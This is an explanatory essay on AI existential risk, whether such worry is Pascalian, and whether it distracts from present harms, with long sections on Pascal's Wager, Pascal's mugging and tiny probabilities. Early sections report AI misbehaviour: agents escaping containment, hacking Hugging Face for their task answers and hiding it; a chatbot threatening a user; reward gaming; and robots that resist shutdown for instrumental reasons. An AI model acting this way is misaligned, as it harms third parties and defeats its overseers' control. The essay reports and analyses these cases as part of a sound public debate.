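# Pascal's Wager, superintelligence risk and the claim that it distracts from present harms

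## The two objections and the ideas they rest on

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best human minds in almost every field. Some AI researchers, and some heads of the companies trying to build it, think it could escape human control and cause human extinction. Critics often raise two objections. The first is that this worry repeats the error of Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should live as believers because an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about God. These critics say both arguments let enormous stakes make up for a tiny or baseless probability. The second objection is that the worry draws attention, money and legislation away from the harms AI is causing now.

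People often raise the two objections together. In an April 2024 interview with El País, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the idea that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and complained that it takes the focus away from what matters now. But these are separate claims. The first is about how people reason from evidence and stakes to a decision, and the second is about how talk of extinction affects newspapers, budgets and parliaments.

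The Pascal's Wager objection and the distraction objection are independent. If an asteroid had a one-in-five chance of striking the Earth in 2040, alarm about it would not be Pascalian, but it might well push malaria off the front pages. A pamphlet predicting that a demon will end the world is baseless, but it distracts from nothing if nobody reads it. Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument as explicit premises, all of which concern the effects of the discussion, such as the prominence it gives to technology executives, rather than the probability of the disaster. So showing that the risk is well supported does not answer the distraction objection, and showing that present harms get as much attention as ever does not answer the Pascal's Wager objection.

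The two objections are connected at one point. Calling a shift of attention a "distraction" criticizes it, but whether the shift is a loss depends partly on what the attention goes to. If the asteroid is real, warning people about it may have justified giving malaria less front-page coverage. A critic who wants the second objection to count against worrying about superintelligence therefore needs some view of how serious the risk is.

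### Superintelligence, existential risk and present harms

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. The definition leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are worse than a single brain at many others. The scientific community, for example, can't hold a real-time conversation.

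Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar use a less demanding definition than Bostrom's in their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill they introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. Their definition includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that a developer could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban could therefore cover a machine that merely equalled a competent person at most things, which would fall well short of Bostrom's definition. As a result, two people who disagree about how near superintelligence is may have different machines in mind.

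An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term is also Bostrom's. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) distinguished such risks from disasters that humanity could recover from, including even a world war fought with conventional weapons. One of his examples of an existential risk is a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a computer to find the answer, killing everyone, including the person who asked. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to use the term only for extinction, since most of the public argument is about extinction.

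Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, deepfakes (faked images or recordings of real people), fraud, surveillance and harm to chatbot users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, gives a minor example. An early version of a leading chatbot sometimes produced threats, and one user reported the message "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Nobody needs a forecast to establish such a harm, because it happened to a particular person at a particular time.

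Some events are both present harms and reasons for concern about superintelligence. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built by OpenAI escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. The incident was a present harm to Hugging Face, and Sanders cited it as a reason to ban superintelligence.

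### Expected utility

The first objection is about a way of choosing under uncertainty, and it takes a little arithmetic to see what is wrong, or not wrong, with that way. The usual rule in decision theory is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. To find it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome of the act by its probability and adds up the results:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

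Here each p is the probability of an outcome, given the act, and each u is that outcome's value, or utility.

Take a raffle ticket that costs £2 and has one chance in ten of winning £30. A winner ends up £28 better off and a loser £2 worse off. If each pound is worth the same to the buyer, the expected utility of buying is

(0.1 × 28) + (0.9 × −2) = 2.8 − 1.8 = 1.

Not buying scores 0, so the rule favours the ticket. (Most people value an extra pound less the richer they are, which is why the theory works with utility instead of money.)

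If the chance of winning falls to one in a million and the prize rises to £3,000,000, the sum becomes (0.000001 × 2,999,998) + (0.999999 × −2), which is again exactly 1. The two raffles are equally good under the rule, although the second buyer is almost certain to lose the £2. A big enough prize would make up for an even smaller chance, provided that there is no limit to how valuable a prize can be. Reasoning is Pascalian when the size of the stakes settles the choice in this way, however small or ill-founded the probability.

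The charge that the probability is ill-founded matters as much as the charge that it is small. The raffle's odds come from counting tickets, but there are no past cases of people building a superintelligence to count. Bostrom addressed this difficulty by defining risk in terms of the best current subjective estimate, meaning the probability that a person should assign given what is known at the time. His example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but in Bostrom's view the test was still an existential risk because the people deciding whether to go ahead did not yet know this. That seems right as an account of how to act in ignorance. However, it also allows a person to assign a probability to almost anything, and critics suspect that the probabilities given for AI rest on little evidence.

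### Why a superintelligence might escape control

AI could contribute to a catastrophe without being superintelligent, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. But critics most often target the argument about a machine that pursues the wrong goal and that nobody can stop. Swoboda and colleagues set out this argument in five steps.

The worry about superintelligence begins with the difficulty of saying exactly what one wants. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then he could not eat. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes a similar failure on a small scale, in which developers rewarded an agent for scoring points in a racing game and it learned to go round in circles collecting points without finishing the race. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a well-chosen reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes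 an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

The second step is that some intermediate aims, most plainly staying in operation, are useful for nearly any final goal. Omohundro (2008), a computer scientist, argued that even a chess-playing robot "will resist being turned off" unless its designers take special precautions, because it can't play chess when it is off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot that is sent to fetch coffee and disables its own off-switch because, as the Future of Life Institute quotes him, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Neither robot needs malice or a fear of death to act this way. The same reasoning applies to gaining resources and intelligence, which also help with most goals.

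The third step is the possibility of very fast improvement. The statistician I. J. Good (1966) observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". In the last two steps, people notice that the system is not doing what they meant and try to correct it or shut it down. The system has a reason to resist, and if it is by then far more capable than they are, it succeeds in resisting.

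Much of the argument depends on the step from "useful" to "will do it". A system has a reason to protect itself if survival would serve its goal, but whether a system that people have actually trained would act on that reason has to be tested by experiment. Mitchell does not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control as requiring three things at once: the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use it, and a setting that gives the system access and opportunity. When the report was published in February 2026, it concluded that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough. That conclusion looks dated after the Hugging Face break-in, which involved coordination among agents and attempted concealment. But the break-in was not loss of control as the report defines it,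 because that would make regaining control extremely costly or impossible. Experts' views of the danger range from implausible to likely enough to worry about, according to a summary of the report by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

### From speculation to legislation

For decades only a few academics and writers discussed the subject. I. J. Good thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In 1993 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. The reception was sometimes hostile. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that members of his early audiences stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him. In 2014 the physicist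 Stephen Hawking joined Russell and others in a public warning.

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought the argument to a mass audience. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, announced that he was leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published an influential one-sentence statement with its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The Center wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed the statement, as did Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not.

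The sentence contains no probability and no estimate of what is at stake, so one cannot tell from it whether its signatories were reasoning as Pascal did. It also does not rank extinction above present harms. The press release called it "crucial" to address the negative impacts that people already feel, and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks.

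Two weeks before the statement, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had responded to Hinton and the pause letter by insisting that AI's risks are "real and here now, not in a science fiction future". On the day of the statement, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy. The next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) pointed out that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and asked whether AI was as pressing as the war in Ukraine or climate change. It added that if the signatories really believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once.

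In June 2023 the AI researcher Timnit Gebru described talk of existential threats as a diversion by people with money in AI companies, and an editorial in the journal Nature told readers to stop talking about doomsday. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) replied to the editorial in July. In August *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), published in TIME, argued for discussing both existential threats and present harms.

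Governments discussed existential risk from AI at international meetings in 2023 and 2024, then dropped the subject. In July 2025 Brookings, an American think tank, observed that the Paris summit that year had moved away from existential risk. It approved of the change because it considered superintelligence remote and other harms more urgent.

By late 2026 the theme had returned, this time in legislatures. In March, a draft bill from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the pause letter to support a moratorium on building AI data centres. In September, Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reported that members of Congress were reacting to warnings from Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity. Later that month, Sanders and Casar proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence under penalty of up to 20 years in prison, pause advanced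 AI development until a regulator is operating, and create what Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) called a "Department of Artificial Intelligence". The bill has not passed. In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that several other bills were in circulation, that there was no consensus on what a law should contain, and that the president resisted anything that might slow the industry.

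A speech Sanders gave in the Senate on 2 December shows how closely the two kinds of concern are now linked. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* reports that he moved from lost jobs, privacy and children's well-being to the extinction of the human race. He conceded that the critics might be right but still preferred precaution. A sceptic could see Pascal's reasoning in that concession. The speech cannot settle the empirical question of whether his warnings of extinction helped or hurt the other causes on his list.

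Older writing sorts these concerns into "near-term" and "long-term", as Hawking and his co-authors did in 2014 when they wrote that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". These labels no longer fit well. In November 2026, Common Dreams reported, Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that what people do over the next year will matter greatly, while Hinton gave Congress "maybe a year" to act. Both were talking about the near future, though they gave no date for the catastrophe itself. Brookings had argued for waiting partly on the grounds that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician, but seventeen months later AP was describing models that write their own internal code. The two sides dispute how soon superintelligence could arrive, so calling the risk "long-term" now assumes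 an answer to that question. Some critics reject the question's premise. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, responding to the same alarm, held that no superintelligence is coming and that the danger lies in the people who control the technology.

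## Pascal's Wager, premise by premise

Pascal's Wager takes up a few pages of the *Pensées* ("Thoughts"), the notes for a defence of Christianity that the French mathematician Blaise Pascal left unfinished when he died in 1662. The philosopher Ian Hacking described the Wager's manuscript as two pieces of paper with handwriting going in all directions, full of erasures and afterthoughts, so any tidy version of the argument is partly a reconstruction.

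Pascal argues for betting on God without trying to prove that God exists. He addresses someone who thinks that neither side can prove its case, and he agrees: "Reason can decide nothing here." The other speaker infers that the right course is not to bet. Pascal answers, "you must wager. It is not optional." A person either takes up a religious life before dying or doesn't, so putting off the question forever has the same result as answering no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* identifies three main arguments in the text for betting on God. They rest on dominance, even odds and an infinite reward, and the last is the famous one.

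### From a coin toss to an infinite prize

The dominance argument does without probabilities. If God exists, the believer gains everything and the unbeliever ends in misery. If God does not exist, Pascal says at first, the believer has lost nothing:

| | If there is a God | If there is no God |
|---|---|---|
| Live as a believer | Everything to gain | Nothing changes |
| Live as an unbeliever | Misery | Nothing changes |

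Wagering for God never turns out worse and may turn out better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a free bet on a coin that might be biased to any degree. A correct guess wins $1, and anyone who backs heads gets an extra dollar whatever happens. If the coin lands heads, backing heads pays $2 and backing tails pays nothing. If it lands tails, both bets pay $1. It therefore makes sense to back heads even with no idea how the coin will land.

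The unbeliever objects, "I must wager; but I may perhaps wager too much." A religious life takes time and means giving up some pleasures, which is a real loss if there is no God. The two cells on the right are therefore unequal, and dominance fails.

In the even-odds argument, Pascal supposes that God's existence is as likely as heads on a coin toss and that the gambler stakes one earthly life. If the prize is n lives, the expected gain is ½n − 1, which is zero for two lives and half a life for three. This fits Pascal's view that one "might still wager" for two lives and that it would be imprudent to refuse the bet for three. Since the real prize is an eternity of happiness, the bet is better still. The problem is the probability of one half, which Hacking called "a monstrous premiss". A lottery ticket either wins or loses, but that doesn't give it an even chance of winning.

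The infinite-reward argument has no need of that figure. In the encyclopedia's reconstruction it has three premises:

1. The payoffs are those in the table below, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ can be any finite numbers.
2. Rationality requires a person to give God's existence a probability, p, that is greater than zero.
3. Rationality requires a person to perform the act with the highest expected utility, when there is one.

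| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity, and adding a finite number to it makes no difference. So:

EU(wager for God) = (p × ∞) + (1 − p)f₁ = ∞

EU(wager against God) = pf₂ + (1 − p)f₃ = some finite number

Invented numbers show how much the infinity contributes. Let a devout life with no God be worth 10, and a worldly life 50 whether or not God exists. If the probability p that God exists is one in a billion, wagering against God is worth 50 and wagering for God is still worth infinity. Suppose instead that heaven is worth only 1,000,010. Wagering for God is then worth 10 + 1,000,000p, which beats 50 only if p is above 1 in 25,000. A finite prize always leaves some probability too small to justify the bet, which is why the raffle prize in the previous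 section had to grow as the odds worsened. With an infinite prize, the calculation comes out the same for someone nearly certain that God exists and for someone nearly certain of the opposite.

### The payoffs and the rival gods

Many critics of the first premise would draw the table differently. The philosopher J. L. Mackie suggested that God might already have chosen whom to save. Or God might forgive everyone. The philosopher William James thought God might not reward people who believe for the sake of the reward.

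A more technical objection concerns the use of infinite utility. Decision theorists usually derive the rule of maximizing expected utility from axioms about preferences, and one of these, continuity, rules out infinite utilities. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, explain the conflict with three outcomes: salvation, $1 and nothing. Continuity requires that some gamble between salvation and nothing be exactly as good as a sure dollar. But someone who values salvation infinitely will prefer any chance of it to the dollar, and will choose the dollar only when the chance is zero, so no gamble is worth exactly $1. The first premise therefore violates an axiom that standard theory uses to support the third. This is awkward for Pascal but not fatal, because a defender can reject the axiom, and someone who thought heaven incomparably good might well have preferences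 like these.

The best-known objection is that there are many possible gods. The French philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that "an Imam could reason just as well this way". The philosopher James Cargile showed how easy it is to come up with more candidates, since for every real number x there might be a god who prefers contemplating x to doing anything else. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, a rival god is a problem for Pascal only if it offers an infinite reward and salvation depends on getting the disputed detail right. If Cargile's gods save all believers, whatever number they think God prefers, a believer can ignore the number.

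Diderot's imam does not rescue the unbeliever either. Craig Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, works through a table with one god who saves only Christians and another who saves only Muslims. Christianity and Islam both have infinite expected utility on this table, and unbelief still has a finite one. The Wager no longer picks out a religion, but it does still tell people to pick one. To get unbelief level with the other two, the critic has to add a god who saves only sceptics:

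| | Christian-favouring god | Muslim-favouring god | Sceptic-favouring god | No god |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite | finite |
| Choose Islam | finite | ∞ | finite | finite |
| Choose unbelief | finite | finite | ∞ | finite |

Every row now has infinite expected utility, provided that each god has some chance of existing. The unbeliever need not think the god who favours sceptics is likely to exist, since Pascal's own argument requires only a probability above zero.

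One reply is that invented gods have no tradition behind them. Another defender of the Wager, James Franklin, argues in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory* that Pascal was addressing worldly Parisians around 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Franklin adds that people with real decisions to make, such as safety engineers at nuclear power plants, can't consider gods with strange motives. But the philosopher Paul Saka points out that Pascal's contemporaries knew of Islam, Judaism, several kinds of Protestantism and the pagan religions, and could easily have imagined more. The engineers are also a poor comparison, because they can leave out a far-fetched accident based on what they know about reactors, whereas Pascal says that reason can decide nothing about God.

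The philosophers William Lycan and George Schlesinger appeal to simplicity instead. When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists prefer the simplest. They argue that an absolutely perfect being is a simpler idea than a god with a favourite number, because perfection implies all of God's other traditional attributes. Even if they are right, a perfect being might prefer to save an honest doubter over someone who believed for the reward.

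The most promising reply is to let probability break the tie. Duncan imagines an urn of a million balls, all black except for one white. One ticket wins on any black ball and the other wins only on the white one. If the prize is a million dollars, everyone should take the first ticket, and it would be absurd to become indifferent because the prize had risen to infinite happiness. Yet both tickets then have infinite expected utility. Schlesinger and others therefore add a rule: among options with infinite expected utility, choose the one most likely to deliver the prize. Duncan gets the same result by replacing infinity with a finite number, H, so large that it swamps every earthly good. Christianity then beats unbelief if

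p(Christian-favouring god) − p(sceptic-favouring god) > f/H

where f is a finite sum of earthly gains and losses. Since H is enormous, the right-hand side is practically zero, and the only question is which god is more probable.

This refutes the claim that a god who favours sceptics defeats the Wager however improbable that god is. But Pascal now has to show that his God is more likely than the rivals, which takes evidence of the kind he said nobody had. Duncan thinks the case can't be made, partly because the Gospels contradict one another and were written decades after the events by people who were not eyewitnesses. A Christian historian could dispute this, but the Wager was supposed to make such arguments over evidence unnecessary.

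### Zero, and no number at all

A strict atheist can escape the Wager by setting p at zero. On the usual convention that infinity times zero is zero, the table then gives f₁ for wagering for God and f₃ for wagering against, and nothing in the premises makes f₁ larger. Many theorists think that a rational person gives zero probability only to impossibilities. That rule is contested, because standard probability theory gives zero probability to a radium atom's decaying at exactly noon, although it could happen. But someone who sets p at zero usually claims to have ruled God out, for example by showing that the idea of an all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good being contradicts itself, and few unbelievers are that sure of their argument.

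Pascal has a harder time answering someone who declines to give a probability. If reason can decide nothing about God, then even assigning one half assumes more information than anyone has. Without a value for p, the expected value of wagering for God is undefined, so it can't be the highest. A person might also give a range, and Hájek and Jackson report an argument that the Wager fails if rationality permits a range that includes zero. Pascal seems to need his readers to know nothing about God's existence and yet to know that its probability is above zero. He could retreat to the dominance argument, which requires no probabilities, but then he would again have to show that a person gives up nothing by living a religious life.

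The endless gods also bear on the second premise. Someone who thinks there are infinitely many possible gods, and no reason to favour any of them, may give each an infinitesimal probability, one above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Infinity times an infinitesimal can be finite, so the prize need not outweigh everything else. Pascal apparently anticipated this, since he limits his claim to cases where "there is not an infinity of chances of loss against that of gain". The restriction protects the calculation, but he gives no argument that God's existence meets it.

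### Deciding by a coin toss

The third premise, that one should maximize expected utility, has well-known difficulties. The St Petersburg game has an infinite expected payoff, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play it. Also, a common defence of the rule appeals to averages over many repetitions, but nobody gets to repeat the choice of how to live. The philosopher Antony Duff argued in 1986 that the conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true, and Alan Hájek developed the point in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003).

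Suppose an unbeliever tosses a fair coin, intending to wager for God on heads and against on tails. The expected utility of this plan is

(½ × ∞) + (½ × a finite number) = ∞

which is exactly what wagering for God outright would bring. The coin could be a die or a lottery ticket, since a millionth of infinity is also infinity. In fact no device is necessary. A person who ignores Pascal and goes for a beer still has some chance of ending up a believer, and that chance multiplied by infinity is infinity again. So does a devil-worshipper. Every act has the same infinite expected utility, and the third premise recommends nothing, because no act comes out on top. Pascal's argument works for any positive probability of God's existence because infinity swallows the probability, and it fails to single out belief for the same reason.

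Rejecting Pascal's premises may not be enough to escape this result. If a person gives even a tiny probability to the Wager's being set up as Pascal thought, their own calculation includes an infinite payoff, and every act again has infinite expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "Pascal's Revenge". It applies even to a critic who thinks the set-up is almost certainly nonsense, because that critic still gives it some chance of being right.

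Bradley Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can’t Evade Pascal’s Wager*, replies that the coin-tosser has to think about what happens after tails. A ticket with a 10% chance of $500 is worth $50 before the draw and nothing once it has lost. Similarly, a person who tosses tails is an unbeliever with no prospect of the prize, and whatever made the first toss rational makes another one rational. Anyone who keeps tossing will eventually get heads with probability 1. Monton concludes that it is more sensible to skip the tossing and believe now.

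This is a good answer to someone who randomizes on purpose, but Monton admits that it leaves two gaps. A person could plan to wait 50 years and then believe, and the plan would have infinite expected utility as long as there was some chance of living to carry it out. The reply also doesn't help if people can't believe at will and can only try to, because someone who isn't trying may come to believe anyway. Pascal himself accepts that his unbeliever can't simply decide to believe, so he can't set this case aside.

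Other defenders change the value of the prize. Hájek offers four versions of the Wager in which the conclusion does follow:

- Salvation is worth ω, an infinite number in a system where half of ω is smaller than ω.
- Value has an earthly and a heavenly part, and any gain in the chance of heaven outweighs any earthly gain.
- What counts is average happiness over infinite time, so that a finite earthly life adds nothing to the average.
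- Salvation is worth a finite amount, large enough to persuade the most sceptical person who gives God any finite positive probability.

In each version, a coin toss is worth less than outright belief. Hájek objects that none of these versions fits Pascal's theology. Pascal held that adding one to infinity changes nothing, which suits the idea that salvation is the best thing possible. But ω + 1 is greater than ω, and any finite reward could be larger. Hájek sees this as a dilemma. If halving the chance of salvation makes a difference, so does adding to its value, and then salvation is not the best thing possible.

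The dilemma matters to anyone who wants to defend exactly what Pascal wrote. It matters less to a modern defender, who can give up the claim that nothing could be better than salvation and say that a 0.9 chance of an infinite good is better than a 0.1 chance. Paul Bartha's *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (2007) instead replaces ordinary utilities with relative ones, which compare options by the ratio between their advantages over a common baseline. The mixed-strategies objection therefore defeats Pascal's own calculation but not every argument like it. The repaired versions still face the problem of rival gods, and once chances of an infinite prize can be ranked, it matters which god is most probable.

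### A reason to believe, but no evidence

The unbeliever accepts the calculation but still can't believe. Pascal advises behaving like a believer, "taking the holy water, having masses said", until belief follows, and he admits that this will "deaden your acuteness". He also promises that the convert will become honest, humble and generous and will "gain in this life". If that were true, belief would not be a gamble, since the believer would be better off even if God did not exist. But this is a factual claim about religious people's lives, and it needs evidence.

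Pascal offers a practical reason to believe in God, like a reason to take a pill that would make one believe something comforting. His calculation leaves p, the probability that God exists, unchanged. Critics have long objected to believing for such reasons. The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford argued that believing on insufficient evidence harms society by making people credulous. One can accept that wagering is practically rational and still hold that beliefs should follow the evidence.

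The objection is much weaker against acting on a possibility without believing in it. A homeowner can buy fire insurance because of how bad a fire would be, without believing that the house will burn down. Some modern defenders read the Wager this way, as advice to make a religious commitment rather than to believe, though Pascal wanted the commitment to end in belief.

### What makes an argument like Pascal's

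An argument can resemble the Wager in some respects and not in others, so it helps to check five features separately:

1. Infinite stakes. With a finite prize or loss, some probability is too small to justify the bet.
2. Indifference to the size of the probability. One can test for this by asking whether the advice would change if the probability were a thousand times smaller.
3. Absence of evidence. Pascal grants at the outset that reason can't settle the question, and he asks only that the probability be above zero.
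4. Rival wagers of equal force. The same reasoning, with a different god in the table, supports an incompatible choice, and no evidence favours one god over another.
5. A reason for believing instead of a reason to think something true. The size of the reward is supposed to change what a person believes, although it has no bearing on whether the belief is correct.

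## Pascal's mugging and the problem of tiny probabilities

Infinity causes most of the technical trouble in Pascal's argument, but forbidding infinite prizes does not solve the problem if someone else chooses the size of the prize. That person can always name a finite prize large enough to make up for the doubt.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation for huge numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes in it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

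The threat is finite and almost certainly false, but the calculation depends on how improbable it is. One formal version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, gives a hypothesis a starting probability of about 1 in 2ᵏ, where k is the length in binary digits of the shortest computer program that describes it, so each extra digit halves the probability. But some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so the number of victims can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. Suppose that going from two arrows to three makes the program ten digits longer. The probability then falls by a factor of about 1,000, while the number of victims rises from 7.6 trillion to a number with more digits than the observable universe has atoms. Yudkowsky would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than pay, but he could not satisfactorily explain what was wrong with the calculation,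 and he worried that a machine built to follow it would hand over the money.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, retold the story as a dialogue with more manageable numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a business deal instead. He claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to be able to grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has such powers at one in a quadrillion, and the chance that he has them and would also keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The ten livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, and he counts 2,000 happy days as exactly twice as good as 1,000. At those odds, a promise of 10 quadrillion extra days would be a fair price for the wallet. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, so the expected gain in happy days is

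(10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶) − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99.

Pascal says he has been having doubts about infinite values. The mugger assures him that his own powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal has a better answer. He gives the mugger one chance in 1,000 of paying back ten times the wallet's contents, but when the mugger offers 2,000 times as much, Pascal doubts that he even has that much money. Baumann (2009) develops this idea in *Counting on numbers*, a reply to Bostrom, arguing that the bigger the promise, the less credible it is. If the chance of receiving N days is 1 in N², for example, a promise of N days is worth only 1/N of a day, so raising the offer makes it worth less. Bostrom's mugger avoids this problem by asking how likely he is to keep any promise, "however extravagantly generous". Pascal replies with a single probability that doesn't depend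 on N, so the mugger can make N as large as he likes. Pascal should not have given one probability for every promise. To be safe from all muggers, though, he would need the probability to fall at least as fast as the promise grows, and Yudkowsky's point was that a preference for simple hypotheses does not guarantee this.

Another reply is that paying might be just as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. One reader raised this under Yudkowsky's post, and another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. For the reply to work, the two probabilities would have to be exactly equal, because even a tiny difference becomes enormous when multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3.

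### The St Petersburg game

The mathematics behind the mugging is three centuries old. In the St Petersburg game, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli devised, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. In the modern version, heads on the first toss pays £2, heads on the second pays £4, heads on the third pays £8, and so on. The expected payoff is

(½ × 2) + (¼ × 4) + (⅛ × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

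In the St Petersburg game, half of all players win £2, and only one in 512 wins more than £1,000. The game's expected value is infinite because of prizes that almost nobody wins, each just large enough to offset its improbability. The mugger in effect offers one such prize, but makes it more than large enough to offset its improbability.

Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli answered in 1738 by measuring the prizes in utility instead of money. If utility rises with the logarithm of the winnings, the game is worth only £4 (ignoring what the player already owns). But the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that if utility has no upper limit, prizes that grow fast enough make the game's expected utility infinite again.

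The philosophers Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, treat a stranger feature of the game as the more fundamental problem. Every prize is finite, so the game is worth more than any prize a player could win. Suppose there are two separate games of this kind, A and B. Whatever B pays, the player would rather swap the winnings for a turn at A, yet before either game starts, A is no better than B.

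### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas show that every alternative to maximizing expected utility also has a serious drawback. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, which seems an excellent trade. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and continues to multiply the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999 with each new offer.

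| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | just under 1 in 2 |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | just under 1 in 100 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 in 10²² |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. After 50,000 trades, the person has exchanged a certain year of life for almost certain death that night.

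There are three ways to respond. One is to accept that the last ticket is better than the first and, more generally, that for any sure prize and any tiny probability, a chance of winning a large enough prize is better than the sure one. This view is called fanaticism, though Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness. Another is to refuse one of the trades, which they call timidity. The third is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. These are the only possible responses, because if a bigger prize could always make up for a slight drop in probability, a chain of improvements would lead from certainty down to any tiny probability, and transitivity would make the end of the chain better than the beginning. The argument does not depend on multiplying probabilities by values, so giving up expected utility does not avoid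 it.

Someone who gives up transitivity can find each ticket better than the one before and still prefer the first to the last. But this person would pay to swap the last ticket for the first and then start trading again. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they think the drawbacks of the other two options could reasonably make someone more confident in doing so.

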